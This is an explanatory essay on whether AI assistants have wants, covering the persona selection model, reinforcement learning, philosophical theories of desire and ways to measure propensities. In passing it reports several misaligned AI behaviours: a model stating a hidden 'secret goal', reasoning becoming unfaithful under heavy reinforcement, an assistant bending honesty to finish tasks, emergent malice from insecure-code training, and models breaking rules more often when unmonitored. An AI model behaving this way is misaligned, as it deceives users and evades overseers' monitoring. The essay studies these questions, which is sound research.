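Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation so broadly that it can describe any behaviour. One of their examples is "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket", so by their definition a language model is motivated to write grammatically. They concede in a footnote that one could model any AI as a collection of seekers, each of which seeks whatever action the AI takes. They find this breadth useful because it lets them treat rote behaviour and the pursuit of goals as two ends of a continuous range, and they say they make no claim about whether the network contains mechanisms shaped like motives. But the definition is too broad to settle whether kindness is a want. A rule about brackets counts as a want in the narrower sense only if the network would find another way to balance brackets when its usual one failed.

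The model also assumes that the order of events hardly affects selection. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that an AI punished early on for an obvious cheat might never try a subtler one that would have been rewarded, so its final motives would depend on the path its training took. They think the model would be of little use for prediction if such effects were strong. Similarly, a network being trained for kindness could settle early on a sympathetic formula that earned enough reward, and so never try the answers it would have given if it were trying to calm the user.

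Oliver Habryka commented on the post that the model also omits reflection. A capable system might examine and revise its own motives, and he expected this to be among the main influences on what powerful AIs want. Mallen agreed in May 2026 that reflection was the model's most important omission and said it might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. If so, an assistant that began with only a habit of comforting people could think about what the habit was for and come to value their comfort, or decide that the habit was pointless and drop it.

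## The view that the wants belong to a character learned from text

A network may learn what caring about someone involves from the text it is first trained on, without needing rewards. That text is full of people who want things, and predicting what they will do next often requires working out what they want. Some researchers therefore think that later training picks out a character the network can already write, and that any wants an assistant has belong to that character.

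### From text prediction to an assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state this view most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and do not claim the basic idea as their own. In one of their examples, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps write a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that continuing such a story requires modeling what Linda and David each believe and want.

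A base model can write an assistant's lines in the same way. If its input looks like a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that writes its lines. In their view, demonstrations and rewards refine the network's model of the Assistant, including its personality, beliefs and goals. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of their account for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals we can discuss even though he isn't real.

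The version on a discussion forum, *The persona selection model*, describes the process in terms of probability. A base model has learned a distribution over characters, and each training example is evidence about which of them the Assistant is. As in Bayes' rule,

new share ∝ old share × probability that the character would give this answer.

Suppose the network at first gives some probability to each of three characters who might answer the user panicking about a presentation. A caring friend and a flatterer would each give a kind answer 90 per cent of the time, and a brusque expert 20 per cent. If the slides contain a mistake, the friend would point it out 80 per cent of the time, the flatterer 10 per cent and the expert 90 per cent.

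| Character | Share at the start | After training on two kind answers | After one more answer, which corrects a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring friend | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Flatterer | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Brusque expert | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Two kind answers almost eliminate the expert. The friend stays one and a half times as likely as the flatterer, because both would have given those answers. The chance that the Assistant points out a mistake falls from 71 to 54 per cent, although no training example involved a mistake. Shapira and colleagues traced a similar drift to correlated features; here it comes from a change of character. A single answer that corrects a mistake makes the friend by far the most likely of the three.

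Marks and colleagues don't think training follows this rule exactly. Assistants contain some internal features that their base models lack, and small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have acquired the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

### One network, a nurse and a villain

A single network can write a scene in which a nurse calms a frightened patient and a villain taunts him. Both characters speak grammatically, and both may know the correct dose of the patient's medicine, which the nurse measures out and the villain doubles. The network uses grammar and medical knowledge to write both characters, but only the nurse is kind.

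If the friend, the flatterer and the expert all write grammatically 99 per cent of the time, a grammatical answer doesn't favour any of them over the others. Rewarding kind, grammatical answers should therefore change the Assistant's character without making it care about grammar, which remains a tool for writing whatever the character would say.

The same division explains some odd mistakes. When a model claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limits rather than the Assistant's intentions. Similarly, an author who thinks water boils at 50°C may give that belief to a character who is supposed to be a competent chemist.

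The character a network plays affects how much skill it shows. A toddler's lines, for example, ought to contain grammatical errors. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on mathematics problems while it played characters with different jobs, temperaments and levels of education. Its accuracy across characters ranged from 28.6 to 46.0 per cent on a hard set of problems and from 81.1 to 84.9 per cent on an easier set. The weights were the same each time, so a poor score in one role does not show that the network lacks the skill.

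Cruel characters may also be harder for an assistant to play. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked chat models to portray 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Automated raters deducted points for out-of-character speech, thoughts or actions, and average scores fell from 3.21 for the paragons to 2.62 for the villains. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned two scheming monarchs into a pair who shouted insults and threats.

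A shouting match can be grammatical, and the raters did not score grammar, so the contrast between nurse and villain still holds. But the Assistant's kindness may carry over into other roles, or its training may have weakened the skill of writing manipulation. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they tested only finished chat models. Villains also made up only 2.6 per cent of the portrayals in their full dataset, so models may have had less practice with villains.

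### Traits that arrive together

If training selects a whole character, a reward for kind answers should bring in the other traits that kind people have in text. Such people may be patient and keep confidences, but they may also tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the familiar example of developers who wanted a cheerful, friendly and helpful assistant that never embarrassed the company. The model apparently also learned the customer service voice that such a person would use all the time.

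Experiments with narrow training offer some support. One model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of US states as 38. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model only on third-person stories about humans also changed the Assistant's traits, although the stories contained no direct evidence about it. Studies of networks' internals offer evidence too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for traits form early in training on text prediction and can still steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detect emotion as well in base models as in assistants.

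If the wants belong to a character learned from text, developers could write the character they want in advance. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that starts from a constitution, a written statement of values. A text generator follows the constitution to write short first-person reflections, and the researchers insert these into the documents that the network learns to predict. Later training only has to attach the assistant to this character.

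Text contains many sorts of kind people, so almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. A commenter on *The persona selection model* made this complaint about an experiment in which a model that learned to write insecure code became malicious in other ways. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so people could also have counted a harmless model as support for the view. The reply was that the training examples looked deliberate, and that the trained model was more malicious than the original. The commenter conceded that the bird names result was harder to explain away. A fair test for kindness would require writing down beforehand which traits should come with it.

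### When reinforcement goes beyond the characters

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a post of June 2026, argues that heavy training by reward does more than select among characters learned from text. Its example is a network that can predict three people: rude Larry, polite Bob, and clever, honest Alice. Demonstrations of good answers make Bob and Alice more likely. If rewards worked the same way, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers should still sound human. With enough reinforcement, however, this reasoning can become harder for people to read and less faithful to how the model reached its answer, which becoming more like Alice would not explain. The post reports no measurements of its own, and it allows that light reinforcement may still look like selection.

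A formula from Oh and colleagues helps to locate the problem. In their simplified account of training on checkable answers, each style of reasoning has a starting probability and a chance μ of reaching the correct answer. Training multiplies the starting probability by

1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ

and rescales, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a patient tutor and a terse solver start out equally likely, the tutor gets 30 per cent of problems right and the solver 60 per cent, and β is 0.5. The solver's share then rises to 62 per cent, although nobody objected to patience.

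That is still selection, but by competence, and it does nothing to preserve kindness. Its effect is also limited. However weak the penalty, a bizarre style that always succeeds can become at most twice as common relative to an ordinary style that succeeds half the time. If it started at one in a million, it would still be very rare. So if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable on problems that ordinary reasoning can often solve, this kind of selection cannot be the whole cause.

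Marks and colleagues accept that rewards can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character, as in networks that learned chess and Go without human games to copy. They expect assistants to be different because a network that can already model people can adapt that machinery, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many uses. They are unsure whether a network treats its written reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or as rough work for composing the Assistant's lines. If it is rough work, the reasoning could become strange while the Assistant stayed in character. Their impression is that this view predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded training with rewards.

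A commenter who drew on AI 2027, a detailed forecast of AI development, expected heavy reinforcement to distort the Assistant itself. The Assistant might stretch its ideas of honesty and kindness whenever they got in the way of a task, until it no longer resembled anyone in the training text.

A want could also lie outside every character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that is rewarded in training for keeping users engaged and learns to search among its characters for one the user finds engaging. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it. Kindness could similarly depend on both the network and a character. The network might have a habit of switching to a caring character in response to words of distress, and this habit would turn the character's want on and off.

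Marks and colleagues did find that the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. They wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem, which it likes, if a coin landed heads, and asked it to help poison a city's water, which it dislikes, if the coin landed tails. The network then had to continue the user's message with the result of the flip. It wrote heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. The bias towards the preferred task held across many of the 50 variants, while the base model typically gave each outcome about even odds. The experiment does not show whether the network itself acquired preferences or the Assistant's traits leaked into everything the network writes.

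### Portrayed and possessed wants

Even if the Assistant is kind, its wants may be no more real than Hamlet's. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends describing chatbots as playing roles, so that people can use words like "knows" and "thinks" without crediting the models with human characteristics they lack. Murray Shanahan takes the same view of desires in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), where he says that a chatbot professing a desire for self-preservation is "mere" role play. He thinks a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between role play and the real thing.

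Marks and colleagues describe a want that seems to belong only to a character the model was playing. They wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that training would have encouraged that goal. The model probably chose a secret goal that fit the character.

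*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the opposite view, realism about characters. Realists of this kind hold that the characters in conversations with language models exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that their earlier mental states cause later ones. They take no position on whether the characters are conscious.

A want in the sense used here does not require consciousness, but it must aim at an outcome. That aim is hard to check when a character is being portrayed, because a portrayed want can produce behaviour as flexible as a real one. If a nurse in a story finds the medicine cabinet locked, the writer has her look for the key because a nurse who wanted to help would do so. The writer chooses this action because it is plausible, not to get medicine to anyone. The difference shrinks when an assistant can send messages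 and run programs, since it then carries out the character's actions in the world.

The difference should still show where the character would plausibly fail. A network that was only portraying a kind but ill-informed nurse would repeat her mistaken advice even if it knew better, whereas one that wanted the patient to recover would correct it. Oh and colleagues recorded lower mathematics scores in some roles, which looks like such portrayal, though an irrelevant role may just have distracted the model.

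### What drives the character

Identifying the character also does not establish its motives. A kind nurse in a novel could be acting out of care, a desire for approval or habit, and a network that learned kindness from such characters could have learned any of the three.

In 2026 another group of researchers proposed a "science of model intentions" to deal with this. They accept persona selection as a good first approximation, but want to know what explains a character's behaviour in each situation. The table applies their levels to a kind assistant.

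| Level | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model does with a given input | It suggests one practice run and some rest |
| Intention | The objective it pursues in that conversation | Calming this user down |
| Drive | A fairly stable disposition towards certain actions or outcomes | Comforting people in distress |
| Value | A standard for what counts as good or bad | Users should be better off afterwards |
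| Priority | Which drive or value prevails in a conflict | Honesty comes before comfort |

Developers already write constitutions that set out the priorities they want a model to have. The group proposes the reverse, called inverse constitution learning, which would reconstruct a model's actual priorities from its behaviour, its explanations and its internal activity. They want to know which drives override which, so a list of traits would not be enough. They might find, for example, that a model's avoidance of harm overrides its helpfulness, and then try to predict when this happens. Ordinary conversations rarely reveal this because, as Mallen and Shlegeris pointed out, different motives can fit the same training equally well. The researchers would therefore also test the model in situations that force drives into conflict, and intervene on the network itself.

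This plan has not yet produced results. The researchers admit that English words such as "drive" and "value" may fit a network's internal organisation badly. One model's sycophancy, for instance, might be a mixture of seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure. They also define drives to include dispositions towards actions, not just outcomes, so a reconstructed constitution could rank comforting people near the top even if the assistant did it purely from habit.

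## The view that wanting needs a system of values

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells this "Radioman" case because it is awkward for the action-based theory of desire, which holds that desiring something means being disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theory the most widely held. It implies that Radioman desires to turn radios on, which seems wrong. Similarly, an assistant that comforts everyone who types an anxious sentence might be disposed to comfort people without wanting to.

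Some philosophers conclude that wanting requires a system that assigns value to outcomes, and that a tendency to act is never enough. This is stricter than the definition used so far, under which Radioman would count as wanting something if he fetched batteries for a dead radio. The stricter view also raises a problem about chat assistants, because developers usually freeze a network's weights before releasing it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the idea that learning finds a solution and then stops as one of the field's unexamined assumptions. If wanting depends on learning from rewards, a frozen network may want nothing, however it behaves.

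### What makes an outcome reinforcing

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske took the desire for an outcome to be the state that makes the outcome reinforcing. A hungry bird that eats a red pellet becomes more likely to peck at the next one. The same pellet may not reinforce pecking in a bird that has just eaten. On Dretske's account, the difference is that only the hungry bird desires food.

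Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how Dretske's theory treats belief. The bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and it learns to peck when in that state partly because the state correlates with the presence of pellets. Dretske would then say that the bird believes there is a pellet in front of it, and that its pecking is an action.

An assistant might well meet the conditions for belief. Signs of distress in a message produce a pattern of internal activity, and training links that pattern to sympathetic replies because it correlates with distress. The conditions for desire are harder to meet. Kind answers were reinforcing because raters preferred them and a reward model learned to imitate the raters, but neither the raters' preferences nor the reward model is a state of the network. Once the weights are frozen, nothing reinforces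 the network. Read literally, Dretske's definition therefore implies that the network has no desires.

Read that way, the definition also seems too strict for people. Suppose a drug stopped someone from learning for an hour. She would still want a glass of water, and would try the kitchen if the bathroom tap was dry. A defender of Dretske could answer that her thirst would make water reinforcing again once the drug wore off. This answer would work for a frozen network only if the network had a state of its own that did the reinforcing when learning resumed.

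Daniel Dennett asked why Dretske required learning to set up the connection between state and behaviour, when evolution or design could do so too. One reply is that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying but accepts the requirement, because he thinks the theory is too easy to satisfy even with it. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" in response to certain internal patterns because those patterns occur with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions for action, but it doesn't pursue anything. A base model that has learned to put a verb where a verb belongs meets them in the same way.

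### Desire as a state of the reward system

Tim Schroeder proposed in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and in a later book with Nomy Arpaly, that to desire something is to constitute it as a reward. By a reward he meant whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. As Pober explains the theory, the brain's reward system continually estimates the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects next, and it learns when the reward received differs from the reward expected. In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps backward in rhythm with his partner, who smiles. If the smile sets off a positive learning signal in his brain, Juan desired it or something it stands for, such as approval. Radioman's brain produces no such signal when a radio comes on, so he has no desire to turn radios on.

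People keep their desires while they are asleep, so Schroeder identified a desire with a lasting feature of how the reward system is organised. Pober compares it to a light bulb that may be off but would light up if a thought of the desired thing flipped its switch. Unlike a sleeper, a frozen assistant has no bulb, because its developers removed the reward model and the training algorithm and released only the network these had trained. If the whole training arrangement counted as one system, that system would have desired whatever the reward model scored highly, including flattery. It would then have lost its desires when training ended, even though the assistant went on giving the same answers.

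Pober thinks Schroeder should have tied desire to expected reward, not received reward. In Pober's example, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but he then finds it too sweet. Schroeder's theory implies that Marge desired something about frog legs all along and that Homer did not desire the bar. Pober argues that a desire has to move someone to act before they get the thing, and received reward comes too late for that.

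Pober's version makes it easier to count frozen networks as having desires, since an expectation can outlast the learning that formed it. He still defines a desire by its readiness to set off a learning signal, and a frozen network cannot set one off. But his argument about timing depends only on the expectation.

The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more basic doubt about Schroeder's argument from learning to desire. In ordinary speech a reward is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for, while in learning theory it is whatever changes later behaviour in a certain way. Schroeder reasons that rewards are things we desire, that learning theory explains what rewards are, and that it therefore explains what desire is. This argument needs the two senses of reward to coincide. The score in preference training is plainly a reward only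 in the second sense.

### Reasons and a history of learning

Butlin himself proposes that a system is an agent if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to instrumental value, which is how much an output helps to bring later rewards. His main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. A move that earns no points may still be needed to reach a part of the game where points are available, and DQN's learning rule passes credit for those points back to the earlier move. AlexNet's training could not do this, because the network's answer about one picture has no effect on the next picture.

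Butlin concludes that a frozen system, one that has stopped learning, is still an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. He also considers a second network trained to copy DQN's moves. It would play the same game in the same way, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, since its training took no account of what the moves led to. A drawback of this view is that two networks could in principle have identical weights and differ in agency because they were trained differently. That is defensible if agency depends on which standards apply to a system's behaviour, as Butlin holds. It is less useful for predicting what a network will do, which depends on its current weights.

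Chat assistants fall between his examples. On his account, base models are not agents, because the text they see in training does not depend on their predictions. Systems built for bandit problems are generally not agents either. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees what it pays, and each choice leaves the next situation unchanged. Preference training on single answers is a bandit problem if the whole answer counts as one output, because each answer receives a score and has no effect on the next question.

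The conclusion changes if each token counts as an output. Every token becomes part of the input for the next one, and the answer is scored only at the end, so training can favour an opening because of the sentence it makes possible. The network would then be an agent by Butlin's criteria while composing an answer. It would have learned nothing about how its answers affect the user's next message, because no user replied during training. An assistant trained on whole conversations could learn that too.

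Even so, Butlin's agents need not have wants. He warns that his account of goals does not capture the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit, and DQN picks its moves from learned scores without looking ahead. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, comes closer to attributing wants by claiming that systems that search forward using a model of their environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons. One such system, R-Max, keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward in each state. It uses them to work through possible sequences of actions a fixed number of steps ahead, and would still do so if the tables were frozen.

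### Desires as learned valuations

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, describes people as planning systems of this kind. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* imagines an agent called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a simple-minded demon who can edit them. DEDRA builds a model of the world and makes plans. The demon sees only the reward signal and how satisfied DEDRA is. If she was looking forward to something and the reward turns out to be negative, the demon makes whatever she was thinking about less desirable to her. DEDRA therefore ends up desiring food, friendship and many other things, and perhaps reward itself a little, if she happened to be thinking about it when the demon edited her desires.

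Freezing such a system amounts to dismissing the demon, after which DEDRA keeps the desires she had that day and goes on planning with them. Byrnes's account therefore allows a frozen system to have wants, if it has a learned valuation and consults it when planning. He contrasts this with model-free training, in which nobody builds in a planner and foresight may or may not develop inside the network. Training a language model with REINFORCE and its descendants is model-free in this sense. Byrnes also uses "desire" more broadly than "want" is used here, since he includes being unable to resist another cigarette.

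Byrnes gives the brain's innate rewards as much weight as its planning. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that much human helpfulness rests on a drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes us feel good when someone we are dealing with seems pleased, and it also responds when we imagine what our friends would think. A person saving for a car is therefore rewarded with pride months before buying it. He doubts that a reward given from outside can have the same effect. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to start wanting to be noticed following them. He grants that language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, attributes this to their imitation of humans, and takes no position on whether it will last.

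de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates what a reward teaches from what an agent is after. Reward signals have to be simple and innate if they are to drive learning. If they were also the target, science and love would be mere means to more signal, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. The alternative of identifying reward with acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, leaves no explanation of how anyone acquires the goals. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. He defines basic value by its job, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. Nothing in the world needs to answer to it. A man who optimises for holiness can be perfectly intelligible even if there is no such thing as holiness.

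The mind estimates value, so inference can revise the estimate without any new reward. For example, someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. Suppose she had given a 60 per cent chance to the donut being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth nothing, an estimate of 6. If the label is three times as likely on a worthless donut as on one worth 10, Bayes' rule lowers the first chance to a third and the estimate to about 3.3. Her desire for the donut nearly halves before she tastes it, whereas a system that learned only from rewards would have to eat the donut to make the same revision.

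This proposal suits frozen networks better than Schroeder's does. An assistant reads new information in every conversation, and if it carried an estimate of basic value, that information could change what it wanted while its weights stayed fixed. A changed answer would be weak evidence of such an estimate, because a text predictor also writes differently after reading different words. The assistant would need a common quantity that new information could raise or lower and that then affected many different actions. Even people may not have one. Abel and colleagues point out that representing goals by a single reward number assumes that every pair of outcomes can be compared. Some philosophers deny this of happiness and justice, and the same doubt applies to basic value.

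### How a means could become an end

If a system does estimate value, the estimates spread from rewards to the cues that predict them. Pober describes an experiment in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, the learning signal in the monkeys' brains occurred when they got the juice. Later it occurred when the light blinked and no longer when they got the juice, which they had come to expect.

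Temporal-difference learning, the kind of rule that DQN uses, produces the same shift. In its simplest form,

new value = old value + α × (reward + value of the next state − old value),

where α is the step size. Suppose that a clear sentence leads to a user who understands, and that this leads to a reward of 1. Both values start at zero, α is 0.5, and after the fourth conversation the rewards stop.

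| Conversation | Reward | Value of a clear sentence | Value of the user understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Clear sentences are never rewarded directly, but by the fourth conversation their value is 0.69. It rises again in the fifth, after the reward has stopped, because the update uses an outdated estimate of understanding. It then falls, as it should for something valued only as a means. If the developers froze the estimates after the fourth conversation, however, clear sentences would keep that value permanently, whatever they led to. A planner that used the frozen estimates would want to write clearly, in the sense that it would look for ways to do so for no further purpose. In a system that did no planning, the same value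 might only produce a habit, such as using a stock phrase more often.

Fluent text is a poorer candidate than this suggests. Suppose an estimator predicts reward by adding one weight if an answer is fluent and another if it is kind. Every answer is fluent, half are kind, and only the kind ones earn a reward of 1. If both weights start at zero and are updated on the average error with the same step size, the fluency weight first climbs to about 0.31, because every rewarded answer is fluent. It then falls back to zero, because fluent but unkind answers earn nothing. If half the answers were garbled, independently of whether they were kind, and the reward required both fluency and kindness, the fluency weight would settle at a third. Byrnes adds that the order of learning matters, which he calls "finders keepers". A child who has learned that candy predicts a pleasant reward does not learn to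 crave the brain signals that predict the reward equally well, because there is no error left to learn from.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives often become independent of the needs they grew out of. A former sailor longs for the sea, and a good workman takes care over a job even when neither his pay nor anyone's praise depends on it. A skill learned for some outside reason can become an interest. Allport held that such a motive has only a historical tie to the original need, which no longer sustains it.

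Spreading value explains the sailor better than the workman. The sailor is ashore, so he has no dull voyages to correct his estimate. The workman does careful work every day without the old rewards, so its value should fade as it does in the table. Byrnes could say that pride still rewards the workman. Pober also notes that a cue can come to be desired for itself, so predicting a reward may be only the first stage. A language model has no innate source of pride to keep a skill rewarding, unless its developers build one or it has learned something equivalent from human text.

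### What happens to the value estimates after training

Developers who train language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method, do train a value estimator, called a critic. The critic reads an unfinished answer and predicts the score that the finished answer will get. When the next words turn out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes those words more likely. After training, the developers keep the language model and discard the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another widely used method, has no critic and instead compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question, as in the earlier example of the panicking user.

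Neither method leaves the finished assistant with a separate valuation to use. Byrnes writes in *Reward Function Design* that systems with a critic generally judge complex plans by the critic's learned values rather than by the true reward. That fits a brain or a game-playing program that keeps its critic. An assistant trained with PPO answers users without its critic, so any value the critic learned to assign to clear or fluent sentences is normally lost. Some developers build the critic as an extra output layer on the language model itself. They can remove that layer, but the weights beneath it remain, and training to predict reward has already changed them.

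In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue that value plays a part in learning even in policy-gradient methods, though they accept that these methods need no explicit value to act. GRPO's average score is a simple example, since it estimates how well the model is likely to do on a question. But the training program holds that number and never passes it to the network.

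### Valuations inside the policy

The main reply is that a network can value outcomes without a separate part for doing so. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values can lie in how a mind organizes possibilities as well as in explicit value representations. Someone who would never consider mocking a frightened friend does not need to give mockery a low score. Likewise, the answers a network never comes close to writing might show what it values.

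There is also a mathematical version of the reply. As the first section explained, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Turning this round gives the difference in reward between any two answers, *a* and *b*:

reward(*a*) − reward(*b*) = β × [ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) − ln(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*))].

For example, with β at 0.5, training might raise the probability of a kind answer from 0.10 to 0.30 and lower that of a brusque one from 0.10 to 0.05. If training reached the best policy, the reward model must have scored the kind answer about 0.9 higher than the brusque one. Anyone with the models from before and after training could then recover the reward model's preferences from their probabilities, without seeing the reward model.

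This calculation does not show that the preference is a state in the network that produces its behaviour. The calculation needs the starting model as well as the finished one, so the finished network need not contain the result. A list of answers and their probabilities would yield the same numbers. We could do the same calculation for Radioman if we knew how often he turned on radios before and after he acquired his habits.

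A more promising version starts from what language models can already do. Butlin describes a hypothetical chatbot that is good at predicting how a user would respond to each thing it might say. He thinks it could take instrumental actions if it could also evaluate the conversations that might result and use both abilities to choose its words. Text prediction supplies much of the first ability. The second seems learnable too, because developers commonly make reward models by retraining a language model to output a score. Preference training could therefore teach a policy to judge possible answers internally and favour the better ones, without a separate critic remaining after training.

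Being able to judge answers is still only a skill. A restaurant critic can grade a meal he has no wish to eat. The network's internal estimate of how calm the user will be would be part of a want only if it helped determine the answer, so that raising or lowering the estimate changed which of several quite different replies the network gave.

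## Whether behaviour follows difficulty, incentives or price

Several groups of researchers now test language models by making a task harder or easier, or by changing what a model stands to gain or lose, to see which change affects its behaviour. An editor could do the same with a restaurant critic who sends her a careless review. Without knowing what goes on in his head, she could send him somewhere with simpler food, in case the last meal was beyond him, or double his fee, in case he had not been trying.

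### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define a capability as a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, and a propensity as one that varies with its incentives. They express both as a probability,

*p*(*v* | context, system),

where *v* is the behaviour of interest, the context covers the features of the situation that might affect it, and the system stands for the lasting properties of the network. To measure a disposition, a researcher keeps the network the same, changes the context step by step and records how *p* responds.

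The result is a curve, and a single average cannot replace it. Voudouris and colleagues compare a score of 62.5 per cent on a mathematics benchmark to dipping eight objects, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and seeing five react. Hotter tea would produce a higher score, but it would be a mistake to report 62.5 as the tea's temperature.

One proposal is to measure the difficulty of an arithmetic problem by the number of steps it requires, the number of digits in its numbers and the complexity of its carries. A model's capability is then how its accuracy falls as these measures rise, which could be summarised as the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds. Researchers have to define the measures before testing, since otherwise "difficult" would only mean whatever the model got wrong.

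Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure. The researcher would vary how well the user justifies a request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether anything suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. None of this changes what the model is able to write. However, the behaviour they propose to count is giving disallowed procedural advice, which is a poor measure of honesty because a model can be honest whether it gives the advice or refuses. The example better illustrates a propensity to break rules.

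If a model solves 98 per cent of three-step problems but only 20 per cent of twelve-step problems, whether or not the user calls the answer important, that indicates a limit on capability. Forbidden advice in 30 per cent of conversations that don't mention monitoring, but only 2 per cent of those that do, would indicate a propensity if the pattern held however complicated the advice was.

In real cases, one change often affects both a task's demands and its incentives. If a user adds that a patient's life depends on a calculation, the stakes go up, but the model may also write out more steps, which makes the calculation easier. Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features make a problem hard for a language model or give it an incentive to misbehave. They also accept that there may be other kinds of features worth separating besides demands and incentives.

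### When too much fails as badly as too little

More of a capability rarely hurts. Educational testing has a standard formula for this, in which the probability of success is

σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. The function σ is the logistic curve that earlier turned a logit into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and the chance of success always rises with ability.

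Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this formula is wrong for propensities. They imagine a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. An overcautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves, one for each way of failing:

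*A* × σ(*a*(θ − lower limit)) × σ(*a*(upper limit − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and *A* rescales the product so that its peak is 1. For the gamble, the limits are −3 and 1, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. The full formula also makes the curves steeper when the band between the limits is narrow. With a basic steepness of 1, a chooser at −1, in the middle of the band, is certain to succeed. The probability drops to about 0.54 at either limit and to 0.04 two points beyond it. If no amount of the propensity could be too much, the upper limit would be infinite, the second curve would equal 1, and the formula would reduce to the one for capabilities.

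In another of their examples, a system must choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. Suppose one system treats a red pot as if it held an extra $20, while another has no colour preference but cannot tell two sums apart unless they differ by at least $5.

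| Red pot | Blue pot | System that likes red | System that is bad at comparing sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $101 | Wrong | Guesses |
| $101 | $100 | Right | Guesses |
| $100 | $200 | Right | Right |

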